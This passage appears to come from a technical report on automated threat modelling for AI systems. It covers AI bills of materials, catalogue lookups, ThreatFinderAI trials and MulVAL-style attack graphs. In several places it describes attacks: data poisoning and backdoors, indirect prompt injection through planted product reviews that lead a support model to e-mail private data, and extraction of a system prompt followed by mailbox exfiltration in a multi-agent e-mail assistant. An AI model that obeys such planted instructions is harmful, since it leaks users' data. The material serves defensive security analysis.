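A software bill of materials is an inventory of the parts in a piece of software. Versions for AI also list models and datasets. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a voluntary list of minimum elements for these AI versions in May 2026. The list covers much of what a threat-modelling program needs, including the system's components, their producers, the data flows between them, and the origin and sensitivity of each dataset. It has no element for trust boundaries. The group considered including how much a system can decide on its own, which would help in judging the damage from a compromise, but chose not to make it a separate element.

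Actual bills of materials contain much less. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an OWASP tool to generate them for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100.

| Information | Share of bills of materials that contain it |
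|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 10% |
| Information about training | 0% |

Nearly every file had something in the description field, but only 211 of the descriptions, or 0.2%, were meaningful. A program that checked only whether the field was filled in would have accepted almost all of them. The gaps may be partly due to the generator, since a field that is empty in all 97,940 files is probably one it does not fill. Someone who imports such a file into a threat-modelling program will usually get the model's name without the data behind it.

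### What a missing component hides

Leaving a component out of the description removes every threat attached to it, and the output does not show that anything is missing. For example, if the retailer's team draws the assistant as it runs today and forgets the fine-tuning set, which was last used months ago, the output will omit the threats to that set.

| Threat | With the fine-tuning set | Without it |
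|---|---|---|
| Poisoning through tickets that customers write | Suggested | Missing |
| Theft of the stored tickets | Suggested | Missing |
| Interception of tickets on the way to the hosting company | Suggested | Missing |
| Recovery of training data through queries | Suggested, with customers' private details at stake | Suggested, but apparently a risk only to the hosting company's data |
| Copying the model through queries | Suggested, with the retailer's own work at stake | Suggested, but apparently a risk only to the hosting company |
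| Indirect prompt injection through reviews | Suggested | Suggested |

Three threats disappear, and two others look less important to the retailer than they are. In the earlier example, the tool made 30 suggestions, of which 18 applied, and 24 threats applied in all. If the three missing threats were among those 18, the tool would now make 27 suggestions, of which 15 apply:

precision = 15 / 27 = 56%, down from 60%

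recall = 15 / 24 = 63%, down from 75%

A reviewer can see only the precision, which has hardly changed. If experts build the reference threat model from the same diagram, they may overlook the same threats, and the measured recall will not fall either.

Teams sometimes omit parts of the system that they never see. The hosting company, or a supplier further back, collected the data for the model's original training, but the retailer's diagram shows only a connection to a finished model. Google's *SAIF risk map components* treats data sources, data filtering and training data as three separate components, each of which an attacker might target. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) notes that the training data of large general-purpose models may combine sources of uneven trustworthiness, and that analysing software dependencies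 alone may not reveal poisoned data. The retailer can add an entry for the original training data, with the hosting company as owner and "unknown" for the sources. The program can then suggest poisoning as a threat, and the retailer can ask its supplier where the data came from.

Other omissions appear after the team has finished the diagram. Suppose the retailer later gives the assistant a tool that issues refunds. A planted review might now trigger a payment, but the old description lists only the e-mail tool, so no suggestion will mention refunds. Google also warns that a tool may introduce further risks by calling on outside data or another model. Exporting the list of tools from the live configuration at every release would catch the refund tool. The G7 list also includes timestamps for the latest changes to the system and to the inventory, so a program can warn the team when the system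 is newer than its description. Neither safeguard works if an outside company changes what its tool does while the name and the connection stay the same.

A program can also check a description for gaps before it looks up any attacks. The listing marks the model as fine-tuned, so the program can ask for a fine-tuning set if none is listed. It can also flag a data store that nothing reads or a tool that nothing calls. These checks find a missing part only if another entry implies that it exists. If the team forgot to list both the tickets and the fine-tuning, the description would pass.

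## Looking up threats by asset type and lifecycle stage

The simplest way to link a catalogue to a system description is a lookup. A program suggests a threat when the threat's asset type and lifecycle stage both occur in the description. To work well, it has to find both in the same component:

```text
suggest threat T for component C if
  the type of C is among T's asset types, and
  C and T have a lifecycle stage in common
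```

Suppose the catalogue has a record for attacks that poison a system through what it learns from its users, with the asset type "training data" and the stage "live use". The retailer's description contains both values, because the old tickets are training data and most other components are in live use. But the tickets belong to the fine-tuning stage and the assistant learns nothing from its conversations, so a program that looked for the two values separately would wrongly suggest the attack.

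The table below shows the results of applying the rule to the support assistant, using an invented catalogue of ten records. The description has seven components: the front end, the model, the past tickets, the manuals, the reviews, the customer database and the e-mail tool. The program must also treat a language model as a kind of model.

| Threat | Asset type | Stage | Property at risk | Components returned | Applies? |
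|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training data | Data collection, fine-tuning | Integrity | Past tickets | Yes |
| Theft of training data | Training data | Fine-tuning | Confidentiality | Past tickets | Yes |
| Model poisoning | Model | Training, fine-tuning | Integrity | Model | Yes |
| Evasion | Model | Live use | Integrity | Model | No |
| Model extraction through queries | Model | Live use | Confidentiality | Model | Yes |
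| Recovery of training data through queries | Model | Live use | Confidentiality | Model | Yes |
| Direct prompt injection | Language model | Live use | Both | Model | Yes |
| Indirect prompt injection | Retrieval store | Live use | Both | Manuals, reviews | Reviews only |
| Poisoning through live learning | Training data | Live use | Integrity | None | No |
| Tampering with a sensor | Sensor | Live use | Integrity | None | No |

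The program returns nine suggestions, and seven of them apply. The other two are evasion, which is ruled out because the assistant has no classifier, and indirect prompt injection through the manuals, which would require an attacker on the staff.

Suppose the team is mainly worried about the running assistant leaking private data. A filter for live use removes three suggestions, and a filter for confidentiality removes one more, evasion. Four of the remaining five apply, so precision rises only from 78% to 80%, but the filters have hidden three threats that apply. One is the theft of the tickets, which would expose private data but happens at another stage. These filters help the team decide what to read first, as long as someone reads the rest later.

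### From a drawing to countermeasures

ThreatFinderAI, the University of Zurich tool, builds a complete threat-modelling process around a lookup. Von der Assen and colleagues divide it into seven steps.

1. The user names the asset and the security property that matter most, such as customer data and confidentiality.
2. The user draws the system in diagrams.net, an ordinary diagram editor, using 72 symbols for AI assets along with the usual arrows and trust boundaries.
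3. The program reads the drawing file and lists the assets.
4. It looks up threats to those assets in the catalogues.
5. The user reviews the suggestions and adopts some of them. The program highlights those that concern the key asset or property, and the user can filter by lifecycle stage, impact or asset.
6. The program looks up countermeasures for the adopted threats by stage and asset type.
7. The user estimates how often the remaining risks would cause harm and what each event would cost, and the program simulates the total loss.

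The symbols come from ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), whose annexes assign assets and threats to lifecycle stages. It sorts assets into six categories: data, models, actors, processes, environment and tools, and artefacts such as access lists. Von der Assen and colleagues converted ENISA's threats, the OWASP AI Exchange and MITRE ATLAS into graphs and tied the entries of all three to this asset model, which adds the links to components that ATLAS lacks. A user can therefore draw a system once and query any of the catalogues.

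The asset model dates from 2020, though, and fits language-model applications badly. None of its 72 assets is a prompt or a store of documents for retrieval, so the retailer's team might draw the reviews as a "public data set". *Design and Implementation of a Threat Modeling Approach for AI-based Systems* (Sharif, 2023), the thesis in which the tool began, lists the stages for each symbol and places a public data set in data ingestion and data exploration. If a program took the stage from the symbol, filtering for live use would hide the reviews, even though that is when a planted review does its damage. Recording the stage separately for each component, as in the retailer's listing, avoids this.

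A catalogue may also omit an expected link between a threat and an asset. In an example that Sharif takes from ENISA, data poisoning affects processes, environment and tools, and models, but not the category "data". A lookup on the past tickets alone would therefore miss data poisoning. The retailer would still see the threat because the diagram also has a model, but the program would attach it to the wrong component.

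### A test against four experts

Von der Assen and colleagues tested the tool on a platform under development for sharing clinical data and training models on it. Four experts first made a reference threat model by hand. Two specialised in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science, and all four had to consult outside reports and papers. They listed 44 threats. The tool's graph contained 96, including all 44 from the experts' list.

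Seven participants then received the platform's architecture diagram, a written description and a video tutorial. They placed asset symbols over the components, chose the security properties to protect and ran the tool. The experts checked the results. Participants also rated the tool on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100.

| Participant | Background | Asset categories used | Entries in the tool's list | Found all relevant threats | Usability score |
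|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data science | 6 | 1,668 | Yes | 55 |
| 2 | Data science | 6 | 901 | Yes | 70 |
| 3 | Software systems | 6 | 296 | Yes | 85 |
| 4 | Software systems | 6 | – | No | 52.5 |
| 5 | Information systems | 3 | – | No | 52.5 |
| 6 | Pharmacy | 6 | 1,232 | Yes | 75 |
| 7 | Law | 5 | – | No | 45 |

The mean usability score was 62. Von der Assen and colleagues call this acceptable, though it is a D on Sharif's grading scale. The main difficulty was placing the symbols. Several participants did not know how many they could put on one component, and two lost track of the ones they had already placed.

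According to von der Assen and colleagues, none of the seven participants reported any knowledge of cybersecurity, but Sharif mentions that participant 3 had worked in IT security. This participant had the best result in the table, giving the highest usability score and getting the shortest list of the four who succeeded.

Four of the seven participants found every relevant threat, but this is much weaker evidence for lookup than it sounds. According to Sharif's description, the version of the program used in the experiment returned every threat to an asset's category, rather than matching threats to the individual asset. One symbol from each of the six categories, placed anywhere in the diagram, brought up all 96 threats. Sharif knew this and deliberately did not tell the participants. Participant 1 succeeded by using every symbol in the library.

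The participants' selections also explain the failures. Participant 4 used all six categories but did not select confidentiality, so the filter removed relevant threats. Participants 5 and 7 left out whole categories.

The experiment therefore shows that ENISA's list covered the threats these experts found, and that people can retrieve them with the tool if they don't filter too much. Because the tool could return its whole catalogue, the result provides little evidence about whether a lookup can select the right threats for a particular system, and none about threats that both ENISA and the experts missed.

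Precision depends on how many suggestions the user receives, so dividing 44 by 96 gives the correct precision, 46%, only if the tool suggests every threat in the catalogue. A lookup that returned 50 of the 96 threats, including all 44, would have a precision of 88%.

Here the tool probably offered the whole graph to participants 1 and 3, who used all six categories and selected every property the database could filter by. Even for them, 46% is only a rough figure. Some of the 44 are repeats, because seven entries describe someone spoofing, altering or leaking data or models at different places in the platform. Counting each distinct threat once would lower the figure. But some threats the experts did not list may also apply to the platform, and counting those would raise it.

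The length of the lists is a more practical problem. The database has only 96 distinct threats, but the tool lists a threat again for every matching symbol, so participant 1's list had 1,668 entries, an average of about 17 per threat. Sharif counts everything beyond 44 entries as noise, which is between 252 and 1,624 entries for the four successful participants. This overstates the number of wrong suggestions, since many entries are duplicates of right ones, but the user still has to read through them. Listing each threat once, with the affected components beside it, would cut even the longest list to 96 rows. To reduce the number of distinct threats, Sharif suggests dividing the six categories more finely, but warns that this could leave out relevant threats.

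### Filtering at a law firm

In a second evaluation, von der Assen and colleagues used ThreatFinderAI at a legal advisory company that was considering using a language model to draft objection letters. The design put customer records on one cloud platform and the model on another, with an outside service supplying case files. A member of the company chose customer data as the key asset and confidentiality as the key property. A cloud architect then drew the system and selected the OWASP catalogue.

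The tool found ten assets in the drawing and displayed the four that mattered for confidentiality: customer information, case files, the prompt and the output. For customer information it made six suggestions. The architect filtered out threats from the development stages, since the company would not train a model on its customers' data, and three remained:

- sensitive data leaking to the model's provider through the prompt;
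- sensitive data appearing in the output;
- theft of data from the existing customer database.

The company already knew about the third threat, so it concentrated on the other two. The tool suggested countermeasures such as removing personal details from the prompt, filtering sensitive fields and having a person review each letter. This example demonstrates filtering much better than the healthcare experiment does, because the stage filter removed threats for a reason that followed from the design and left a list that a person could read in a minute.

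But there was no reference threat model, so nobody knows which threats the short list left out. It may have missed an attack through the case files, which the team excluded because they came from an outside service and their secrecy was not critical to the company. If the model reads these files, someone could plant instructions in a document that later becomes part of a case. Selecting assets only by whether they need protection can therefore exclude some that an attacker could use to get in.

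The team then estimated the remaining losses over ten years. For customers leaving after a data leak, they entered up to five events, each costing 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs. The program ran 100,000 simulations, drawing the number of events and the cost of each from distributions based on these estimates. The median loss from departing customers was 1.8 million francs, far more than from data-protection fines or a copyright dispute.

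The amounts look too high. One simulation in five produced a loss above 2.67 million francs, although five events at the highest estimated cost would come to only 2.5 million. The team had stated 90% confidence in both ranges, so a total that high should have been rarer. The results for the other two risks have the same discrepancy. The simulation may still help a company see which risk is largest, but it would be a poor basis for a budget.

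### Finer labels and better questions

Giving the program more knowledge about how types relate can improve a lookup. An ontology formally describes kinds of things and their relationships, and a reasoning program can use it to derive facts that nobody entered. For example, if the ontology includes the fact that a language model is a kind of model, the program can apply every record about models to the retailer's assistant.

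*Towards automation of threat modeling based on a semantic model* (Brazhuk, 2021) builds an ontology for conventional systems by combining MITRE's ATT&CK with catalogues of attack patterns (CAPEC), software weaknesses (CWE) and known vulnerabilities (CVE). ATT&CK lists the activities that a defender should monitor to detect each technique, such as the creation of a new process. The ontology uses these links in reverse, so when an analyst labels an arrow in a data-flow diagram with an activity, the reasoning program attaches every technique that involves that activity. Further labels restrict the results, for instance to techniques that work on containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run).

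Activities worth monitoring tend to make bad lookup labels, because monitoring is most efficient when one activity reveals many attacks, while a lookup needs labels that separate attacks from each other. "Command execution" returned 242 of ATT&CK's 692 entries, and "process creation" returned 196. Some restrictions also hardly narrowed the choice. For example, 391 entries carried the label "Windows", compared with 32 for "containers".

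Three developers planning a container-based system tried the method for an hour, using Brazhuk's instructions. The program attached 87 techniques to one component and 15 to the other four combined. Brazhuk designed the trial to find problems with the method and did not score the suggestions, so the trial did not measure their precision.

The developers also wanted to start from five of the most dangerous software weaknesses and find the attacks that exploit them. The ontology could trace only one of the five to an ATT&CK technique, because only a quarter of ATT&CK's entries had links to CAPEC, the catalogue that connects weaknesses to techniques. Reasoning helped where the catalogues disagreed, but it could not supply links missing from both. ATT&CK recorded 157 links to CAPEC and CAPEC recorded 148 to ATT&CK, and merging them gave 204.

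*ADMIn* (Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, 2024) has a team map attacks by hand to a diagram of how AI software is developed. Its taxonomy covers attacks on the dataset, the model and the input. The team starts from a standard diagram with three phases (data processing, model development and deployment), deletes the steps it doesn't use and adds any that are missing. It then notes which attacks apply to each step, and can also sort the results by STRIDE category. Kumar and colleagues argue that for organisations that buy AI software, starting from attacks works better than starting from assets, as STRIDE-AI does.

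ADMIn was tried with the developers of two image-based systems. One identifies New Zealand plants and animals from photos, and the other finds potholes and other road defects. The trials produced reasons for ruling out some attacks.

| Attack | Species classifier | Road-defect system |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the dataset | Ruled out: the data is public | Applies: the data is private and in the cloud |
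| Data poisoning | Applies: someone could compromise the source | Applies: the data comes from customers |
| Denial of service | Applies to the web version | Ruled out: only known clients have access |
| Interception of inputs and outputs | Applies to the web version | Ruled out: the developers trust the cloud provider |
| Prompt injection | Ruled out: the input is an image | Ruled out: the input is an image |

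A lookup by type and stage would have missed most of these distinctions, since both systems have training data and an image model in live use. Some of the reasons would be easy to record. With fields for "data is public" and "input is an image", a program could rule out dataset theft and prompt injection by itself. Trust in a cloud provider does not rule out a threat in this way, because the developers agreed that interception was possible and accepted the risk. A tool should store that decision separately from whether the threat applies, because the decision may change with the provider.

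Deleting unused steps from the diagram can also mislead. Neither team evaluated its model after release, so both removed that step, along with any attacks linked to it. But a team that doesn't check its running model is less likely to notice that someone has poisoned it.

Commercial tools package both types and questions into components. IriusRisk's *AI Threat Modeling & Machine Learning* describes a library of 28 components for AI systems, also available in the company's free edition. The user adds a component to a diagram and receives its threats and countermeasures. *IriusRisk Brings Threat Modeling to Machine Learning Systems* (Rashid, 2023) reports that the library builds on a risk framework from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. The library prompts teams to ask about facts that a type alone does not supply: where the training data came from, whether the system keeps learning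 from users, and whether anyone could extract confidential data from it. Rashid also reports that the library cannot help with machine learning that the organisation doesn't know it is using.

The components rely on a rules engine. According to IriusRisk's *The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, each rule has one or more conditions on the project, a component, a threat or a data flow, and an action to take when they hold. The tool has thousands of rules. It is much more flexible than the two-condition lookup, since a company could write a rule that suggests indirect prompt injection only for stores that the public can edit.

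Looking up threats this way requires maintenance. IriusRisk admits that its earlier system for component questionnaires, which relied on multiple overlapping rules, was confusing and error-prone, and has replaced it with a single editing screen. Customers who create their own risk patterns also have to link the threats themselves. The company has since combined with a competitor, ThreatModeler, which advertises the largest curated library. Size is a weak selling point without precision and recall figures, and neither company gives any when describing its library.

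*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) argues that handwritten rules do not scale, and instead generates rules from the links between techniques and mitigations in ATLAS. This can reduce maintenance, because a program can generate the rules again when MITRE releases a new version. However, the rules start from countermeasures, which ATLAS describes without reference to any particular technology, so someone still has to specify what evidence in a real system would show that a countermeasure is in place.

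### Broad types and unreachable assets

Choosing how broad to make the types involves a compromise in any catalogue. Suppose the invented catalogue had a single type, "data", for both training data and retrieval stores, and the retailer's description used it for the tickets, manuals, reviews and customer database. The same ten records would then return 13 suggestions instead of nine. Three of the four extra suggestions would be wrong, because the program would suggest poisoning through live learning for the manuals, reviews and customer database, which the assistant doesn't learn from.

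The fourth addition is indirect prompt injection through the customer database. The front end puts order details into the prompt. If those details can include a gift message that someone else wrote, the threat applies, and the lookup by narrower types missed it. Precision would fall from 78% to 62%, but the list would contain one more applicable threat. In a catalogue the size of ATT&CK, the same choice of a broad label adds hundreds of entries.

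Lookup also ignores whether an attacker can reach the asset, and finer types don't fix this. The manuals and the reviews have the same type and the same stage, so the rule treats them alike. The same problem arises with the customer-care assistant used to demonstrate the tool in *ThreatFinderAI* (Von der Assen, Huertas and colleagues, 2024). The assistant's model receives passages from the company's knowledge base and from customer forums. If a diagram shows both as the same kind of data, a lookup does not treat the forums as more dangerous. The demonstration diagram includes trust boundaries, but the lookup depends on asset categories and stages.

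The retailer could add a third condition to the rule and suggest indirect prompt injection only for stores with "public" in the "written-by" field. This would remove the wrong suggestion about the manuals, but it would fail as soon as an employee pasted a customer's complaint into a manual as an example, because the attacker's text would then be in a store that only staff can write to.

The lookup also returns nothing for the e-mail tool, because no record in the invented catalogue covers it. Adding a record for misuse of tools would only produce a second, separate suggestion. A lookup checks one component at a time, so it can't find the kettle review attack, which requires combining facts about the reviews, the front end, the model and the e-mail tool.

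## Deriving attack paths with logical rules

To find the kettle review attack, a program needs a rule that combines facts about several components:

```text
Attacker can make Model send out private data if
  Attacker can write to Store, and
  text from Store goes into the prompt of Model, and
  private data goes into the same prompt, and
  Model can call Tool, and
  Tool can send messages to any address.
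```

The capitalised words are variables, which the program fills in from the system description. With an outsider, the reviews, the hosted model and the e-mail tool, all five conditions hold, so the attack is possible. With the manuals in place of the reviews, the first condition fails because outsiders can't write to the manuals. The rule therefore excludes the manuals, which a lookup had wrongly suggested. If the e-mail tool can write only to the customer's address on file, the last condition fails, so the attack through the reviews isn't possible either.

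### Logical attack graphs

A logical attack graph shows how facts and rules combine to give an attacker something they want. Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, introduced the idea. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, define the graph formally as AG = (Nr, Np, Nd, E, L, G):

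- Np is the set of primitive facts, which come straight from the system description, such as "anyone can post a review".
- Nd is the set of derived facts, which the program works out, such as "an outsider can put text into the prompt". These are OR nodes: one rule that leads to the fact is enough.
- Nr is the set of derivation nodes, each of which is one use of a rule. These are AND nodes: every condition of the rule must hold.
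- E is the set of edges, which run from facts to the rules that use them and from rules to the facts they produce.
- L gives each node its label.
- G is the goal node, the derived fact that the attacker is after.

Each node in a logical attack graph is a single statement. This keeps the graph much smaller than some earlier attack graphs, in which each node described the state of the whole network and the number of possible states grew exponentially. When Ou and colleagues tried one of the earlier tools on 10 machines with five flaws each, it took about 15 minutes and produced 10 million edges. Their own program could handle a fully connected network of 1,000 machines on an ordinary computer of the time.

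The saving depends on assuming that attackers never lose a privilege they have gained. This assumption is usually harmless, but it can exaggerate what an attacker can do. For example, if the retailer blocks an account after too many queries, the attacker still has query access in the graph.

### A rule in MulVAL

MulVAL is an open-source tool that derives attack paths through conventional computer networks. Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, describe how it takes facts about flaws and running services from scanners, and facts about which machines can connect from firewall settings. The facts and rules are in Datalog, a simple logic programming language. One of the rules, in plain words, is:

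```text
Attacker can run code on Host with the rights of Account if
  Program on Host has a flaw, and
  the flaw gives a remote attacker the program's rights, and
  Program runs under Account and listens on Port, and
  Attacker can reach Port on Host, and
  Attacker is a potentially malicious person.
```

The fourth condition can be a derived fact. Under another rule, someone who runs code on one machine can reach any machine accessible from it, so the program can chain several break-ins together.

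In the example from the 2006 paper, an attacker takes over a web server and uses it to reach a file server. The attacker replaces a program there and waits for an employee to run it on a workstation. The attacker can change the files either by exploiting a flaw in the file server or by taking advantage of careless sharing settings. Fixing only one of these leaves the path to the workstation open, because "the attacker can change the files" is an OR node.

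The 2005 version of MulVAL had 24 rules. They describe general methods of attack, so a newly discovered flaw usually needs only a new fact, though a new method of attack needs a new rule.

### Rules for machine-learning systems

MulVAL's original rules treat a training set like any other file. A program can use them to derive that an attacker could change the file, but not that the change could make a model on another machine misbehave. Bitton and colleagues added rules for deriving that effect.

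They based their extension on the machine-learning platforms of Uber and Google, which retrain models automatically on fresh data. They identified 15 assets:

- seven for preparing data: the data lake (the central store of raw data), extraction, validation, preparation, the feature store (which holds processed inputs), labelling and feature selection;
- five for producing a model: training, the model itself, the model repository, and offline evaluation and validation;
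- three for running it: online validation, serving and performance monitoring.

They also distinguished 11 kinds of access. An attacker might have access to the whole pipeline, the model, its predictions, or the raw, training, labelled or validation data. A weaker attacker might only have a similar dataset from elsewhere, be able to send queries that return scores or just decisions, or be able to influence what a sensor picks up. The paper separately lists eight kinds of knowledge, from complete knowledge of the pipeline to a general idea of the model's task. These categories are much more detailed than the usual scale from white-box to black-box.

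A predicate is a type of statement with fields to fill in, and the extension adds predicates such as these:

| Predicate | What it records |
|---|---|
| Model | The pipeline, the algorithm and training data that produced the model, and where the files are |
| Model vulnerability | The type of attack that works on the model, such as evasion or poisoning |
| Training data | The pipeline and model that use the data, and the machine that stores it |
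| Data transformation job | The data that goes in and comes out, and the machines involved |
| Retraining trigger | The machine that monitors the model and the one that retrains it |
| Attacker's access | Who has access, to which model, and at what level, such as read or write |

A program can use the job predicate to follow data through the pipeline. If a job runs on a cluster of computers, further rules extend the job and its raw data to every worker machine, so the program can consider a break-in at any of them. Other rules derive access and knowledge from ordinary facts. For example, an attacker who can read the model's file gains knowledge of the model, but if the model is public, an attacker can learn about it without breaking in.

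The rule for one poisoning attack has ten conditions. Two are the presence of a malicious person and a model to attack. To craft the poisoned samples, the attacker must know the task and have a similar dataset, and samples crafted on a substitute model must also work on the real one. To plant them, the attacker needs write access to the training data and its labels, a model that is vulnerable to poisoning, and a pipeline that keeps retraining it. Finally, the attacker must be able to query the model to exploit the result.

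Bitton and colleagues demonstrated the extension on an invented, simplified company network. It had a web server, a prediction service, a training server, a model repository, a feature store, a client application and two firewalls. The web server and the feature store had conventional flaws, and the company put a freshly trained model into service every hour. To keep the graph readable, the researchers considered only one goal, evading the model, and two attack techniques. The program found two paths:

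1. The attacker poses as a client, sends queries to the prediction service and uses the answers to craft an input that the model gets wrong.
2. The attacker takes over the web server, uses it to reach the feature store, exploits a database flaw there to alter the training data, and waits for the model to retrain.

They calculated the risk of each path by multiplying the chances of success by the impact, partly using a severity score based on expert rankings:

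path 1 = 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.2

path 2 = 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.1

They concluded that the company should deal with the first path before the second. But this order depends on a probability that the paper gives inconsistently. Its formula assigns 0.71 to an attack that performs poorly, while the calculation uses 0.35, which makes more sense. With 0.71, both paths would have a risk of about 0.2.

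The second path is the more interesting result because it joins two conventional break-ins to an attack on machine learning. Someone checking only the network or only the model could easily miss it. However, the researchers supplied all the weaknesses, including the model's vulnerability to evasion and poisoning. The program worked out how an attacker could reach these weaknesses but could not discover them. The demonstration also had no reference threat model, so it gives no precision or recall figures.

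### Poisoning the support assistant

Suppose the retailer keeps its old support tickets on a storage server with outdated file-sharing software. It fine-tunes the assistant's model on them every month. A program could derive a poisoning attack as follows:

```text
Facts
F1  Outsiders can reach the server's file-sharing service.
F2  The service has a flaw that lets a remote attacker run code.
F3  The service's account can change the ticket files.
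F4  The ticket files are the model's fine-tuning set.
F5  The retailer fine-tunes the model on this set every month.
```

Derived facts
D1  An outsider can run code on the server.         (F1, F2)
D2  An outsider can change the ticket files.        (D1, F3)
D3  An outsider can change the fine-tuning set.     (D2, F4)
D4  An outsider can influence the model.            (D3, F5)
```

D4 is the goal. The full poisoning rule would add conditions such as knowing the model's task and being able to query it, which any visitor to the website meets.

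If the retailer installs an update that fixes the flaw, F2 is no longer true. The program then can't derive D1, or D2, D3 and D4 from it. But customers write the tickets, so an outsider can also influence the fine-tuning set without touching the server. The program can still derive D3 from this fact because D3 is an OR node.

| Change | Poisoning through the server | Poisoning through submitted tickets |
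|---|---|---|
| The retailer fixes the flaw | Removed | Remains |
| The retailer replaces the tickets with examples written by staff | Remains | Removed |
| The retailer stops fine-tuning the model | Removed | Removed |

The last change prevents only future poisoning, since the current model may have learned from a malicious ticket already.

A lookup would suggest data poisoning in all three cases, as long as the description still contained a fine-tuning set. It would also keep suggesting theft of the tickets after the retailer fixed the flaw. A rule for theft would require a way for the attacker to read the files, so if the flaw was the only recorded way, fixing it would remove the suggestion. This raises precision if the record is complete. If an employee could also copy the tickets and nobody recorded this, the program would drop a threat that still applies.

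### Chains of consequences in Spyderisk

Spyderisk, a risk assessment tool from the University of Southampton, derives threats from a model of a system's assets and their relationships. It uses patterns that each specify the assets and relationships that must be present, the property whose loss causes the threat, and the consequence. When the consequence of one threat is the cause of another, Spyderisk links them into a chain. It then raises the likelihood of each threat according to its most likely cause and repeats the calculation until no likelihood increases.

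Senior and Taylor, in *Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments*, a workshop paper published in December 2025, added patterns for machine learning. Their main example has four linked threats:

1. Training data loses its integrity, which makes the training algorithm unreliable.
2. The unreliable algorithm produces incorrect model parameters.
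3. The incorrect parameters make the model unreliable.
4. The unreliable model makes inaccurate predictions.

The patterns also cover accidents, because the first threat requires only that the data be incorrect, whatever the reason. Spyderisk treats a model as a kind of software process and a training set as a kind of data, so its existing threats to processes and data apply to them automatically. A break-in to a storage server could therefore start the chain.

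Validating the model and detecting the incorrect parameters would break the chain before the last threat. This works for errors that show up in testing, but not for a backdoor such as BadNets, which passes ordinary tests. If the user marked validation as present, the program might wrongly treat the backdoor as blocked. A more accurate pattern would distinguish validation on ordinary data from tests designed to find backdoors.

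Senior and Taylor describe the extension as ongoing work. So far it covers the accuracy and fairness of machine-learning models. The paper shows that the patterns form chains, but it includes no test of whether the resulting threats apply to a real system.

### Rules for language-model agents

Bitton and colleagues did not model prompt injection. In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) later extended MulVAL with rules for applications in which several language-model agents pass work to each other. They added facts about which agents receive the user's input, how agents communicate, which outside services they use and which safeguards they lack. They also started a database of known weaknesses, with 44 records covering 37 versions of language models.

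They built attacks on two applications:

- In a trip planner with three agents, a malicious link in the travel request led the second agent to a website with hidden instructions. The third agent then produced an itinerary that sent the traveller to a place of the attacker's choosing.
- In an e-mail assistant with five agents, the attacker first sent a message that made the assistant reveal its instructions. A second message made it search the mailbox for confidential e-mails and send details back.

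Gandhi and colleagues wrote three rules for the first scenario and six for the second. They report that the resulting graphs captured all the attacks they had demonstrated. This is weak evidence of coverage because the rules describe those same attacks.

The e-mail rules may also model the entry point badly. They start with an agent that receives the user's request and lacks a filter on its input, but the attacker's text arrives in an e-mail that another agent fetches. If the retailer had a similar assistant and added a filter that checked only users' requests, the path would disappear from the graph while the attack could still work. For the same reason, these rules would not produce a path for the kettle review, whose text comes from the document store, so the retailer would need to add a rule like the one at the start of this section.

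### Missing facts and missing rules

Datalog programs normally treat unrecorded facts as false. If the retailer's team doesn't know that outsiders can reach the storage server, F1 is missing and the program doesn't derive the path through the server. The result looks the same as if outsiders couldn't reach the server. A lookup would still suggest poisoning and give the team a reason to check.

Small mistakes in the input have the same effect. In the printed facts for the trip planner, one agent appears as both "travelResearch" and "travelRsrch", probably to save space. A program would treat these as two different agents and miss the path. In Bitton and colleagues' description of their network, the feature store listens on port 3036 but the firewall allows connections on port 3306. If the input files contained this mismatch, the program would not find the second attack path.

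As a precaution, a team can run the program twice, first treating every unknown fact as false and then as true. Any path that appears only in the second run depends on at least one unknown fact that the team needs to check. MulVAL also accepts hypothetical flaws as facts. Neither method helps if there is no rule for the attack.

People have written most of the rules by hand, and coverage is patchy. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022) found 938 papers that mentioned MulVAL, of which 38 extended it. Together with the original work, these provided 257 sets of attack rules and 92 rules about the environment. The survey found that the attack rules covered 42 of the 205 techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK, or 20%. None covered reconnaissance or the ways attackers communicate with machines they have taken over.

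The covered techniques are more popular with attackers than average, accounting for 34% of the links between known groups and techniques in ATT&CK. But Tayouri and colleagues counted a technique as covered even if the rules could express only one way of carrying it out. They did not map Bitton and colleagues' rules (which they count as 53 in a table and 54 in the text) because ATT&CK did not yet include attacks on machine learning. The 20% therefore shows how much rule-writing remained for conventional attacks after 16 years, but not how well the rules cover attacks on machine learning.

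Language models can draft rules much faster. In *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting*, Stevanovic and Wachter (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o to write MulVAL rules and took the facts from three security scanners. They tested the system on 54 web hacking exercises with known solutions. It found at least one path to a compromise in every exercise, usually within half a minute, but many of these paths were unrelated to the solution.

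| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Exercises with a path to the attacker's goal | 54 of 54 |
| Exercises with all the required types of flaw in the paths | 28 of 54 |
| Exercises with none of the required types | 24 of 54 |
| Average share of the required types found | 53.7% |
| Average share of paths unrelated to the required types | 83.9% |

Some of the unrelated paths may be genuine attacks that the exercise's author didn't intend, so 83.9% may overstate the error rate. Stevanovic and Wachter attribute the missed flaws to gaps in both the facts and the rules, but they couldn't tell how much each contributed. They also had to check rules by hand, because the system had no automatic way to test whether a rule made sense. Newer models might write better rules, but the program would still lack any fact that the scanners missed.

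## Retrieving catalogue entries for a language model

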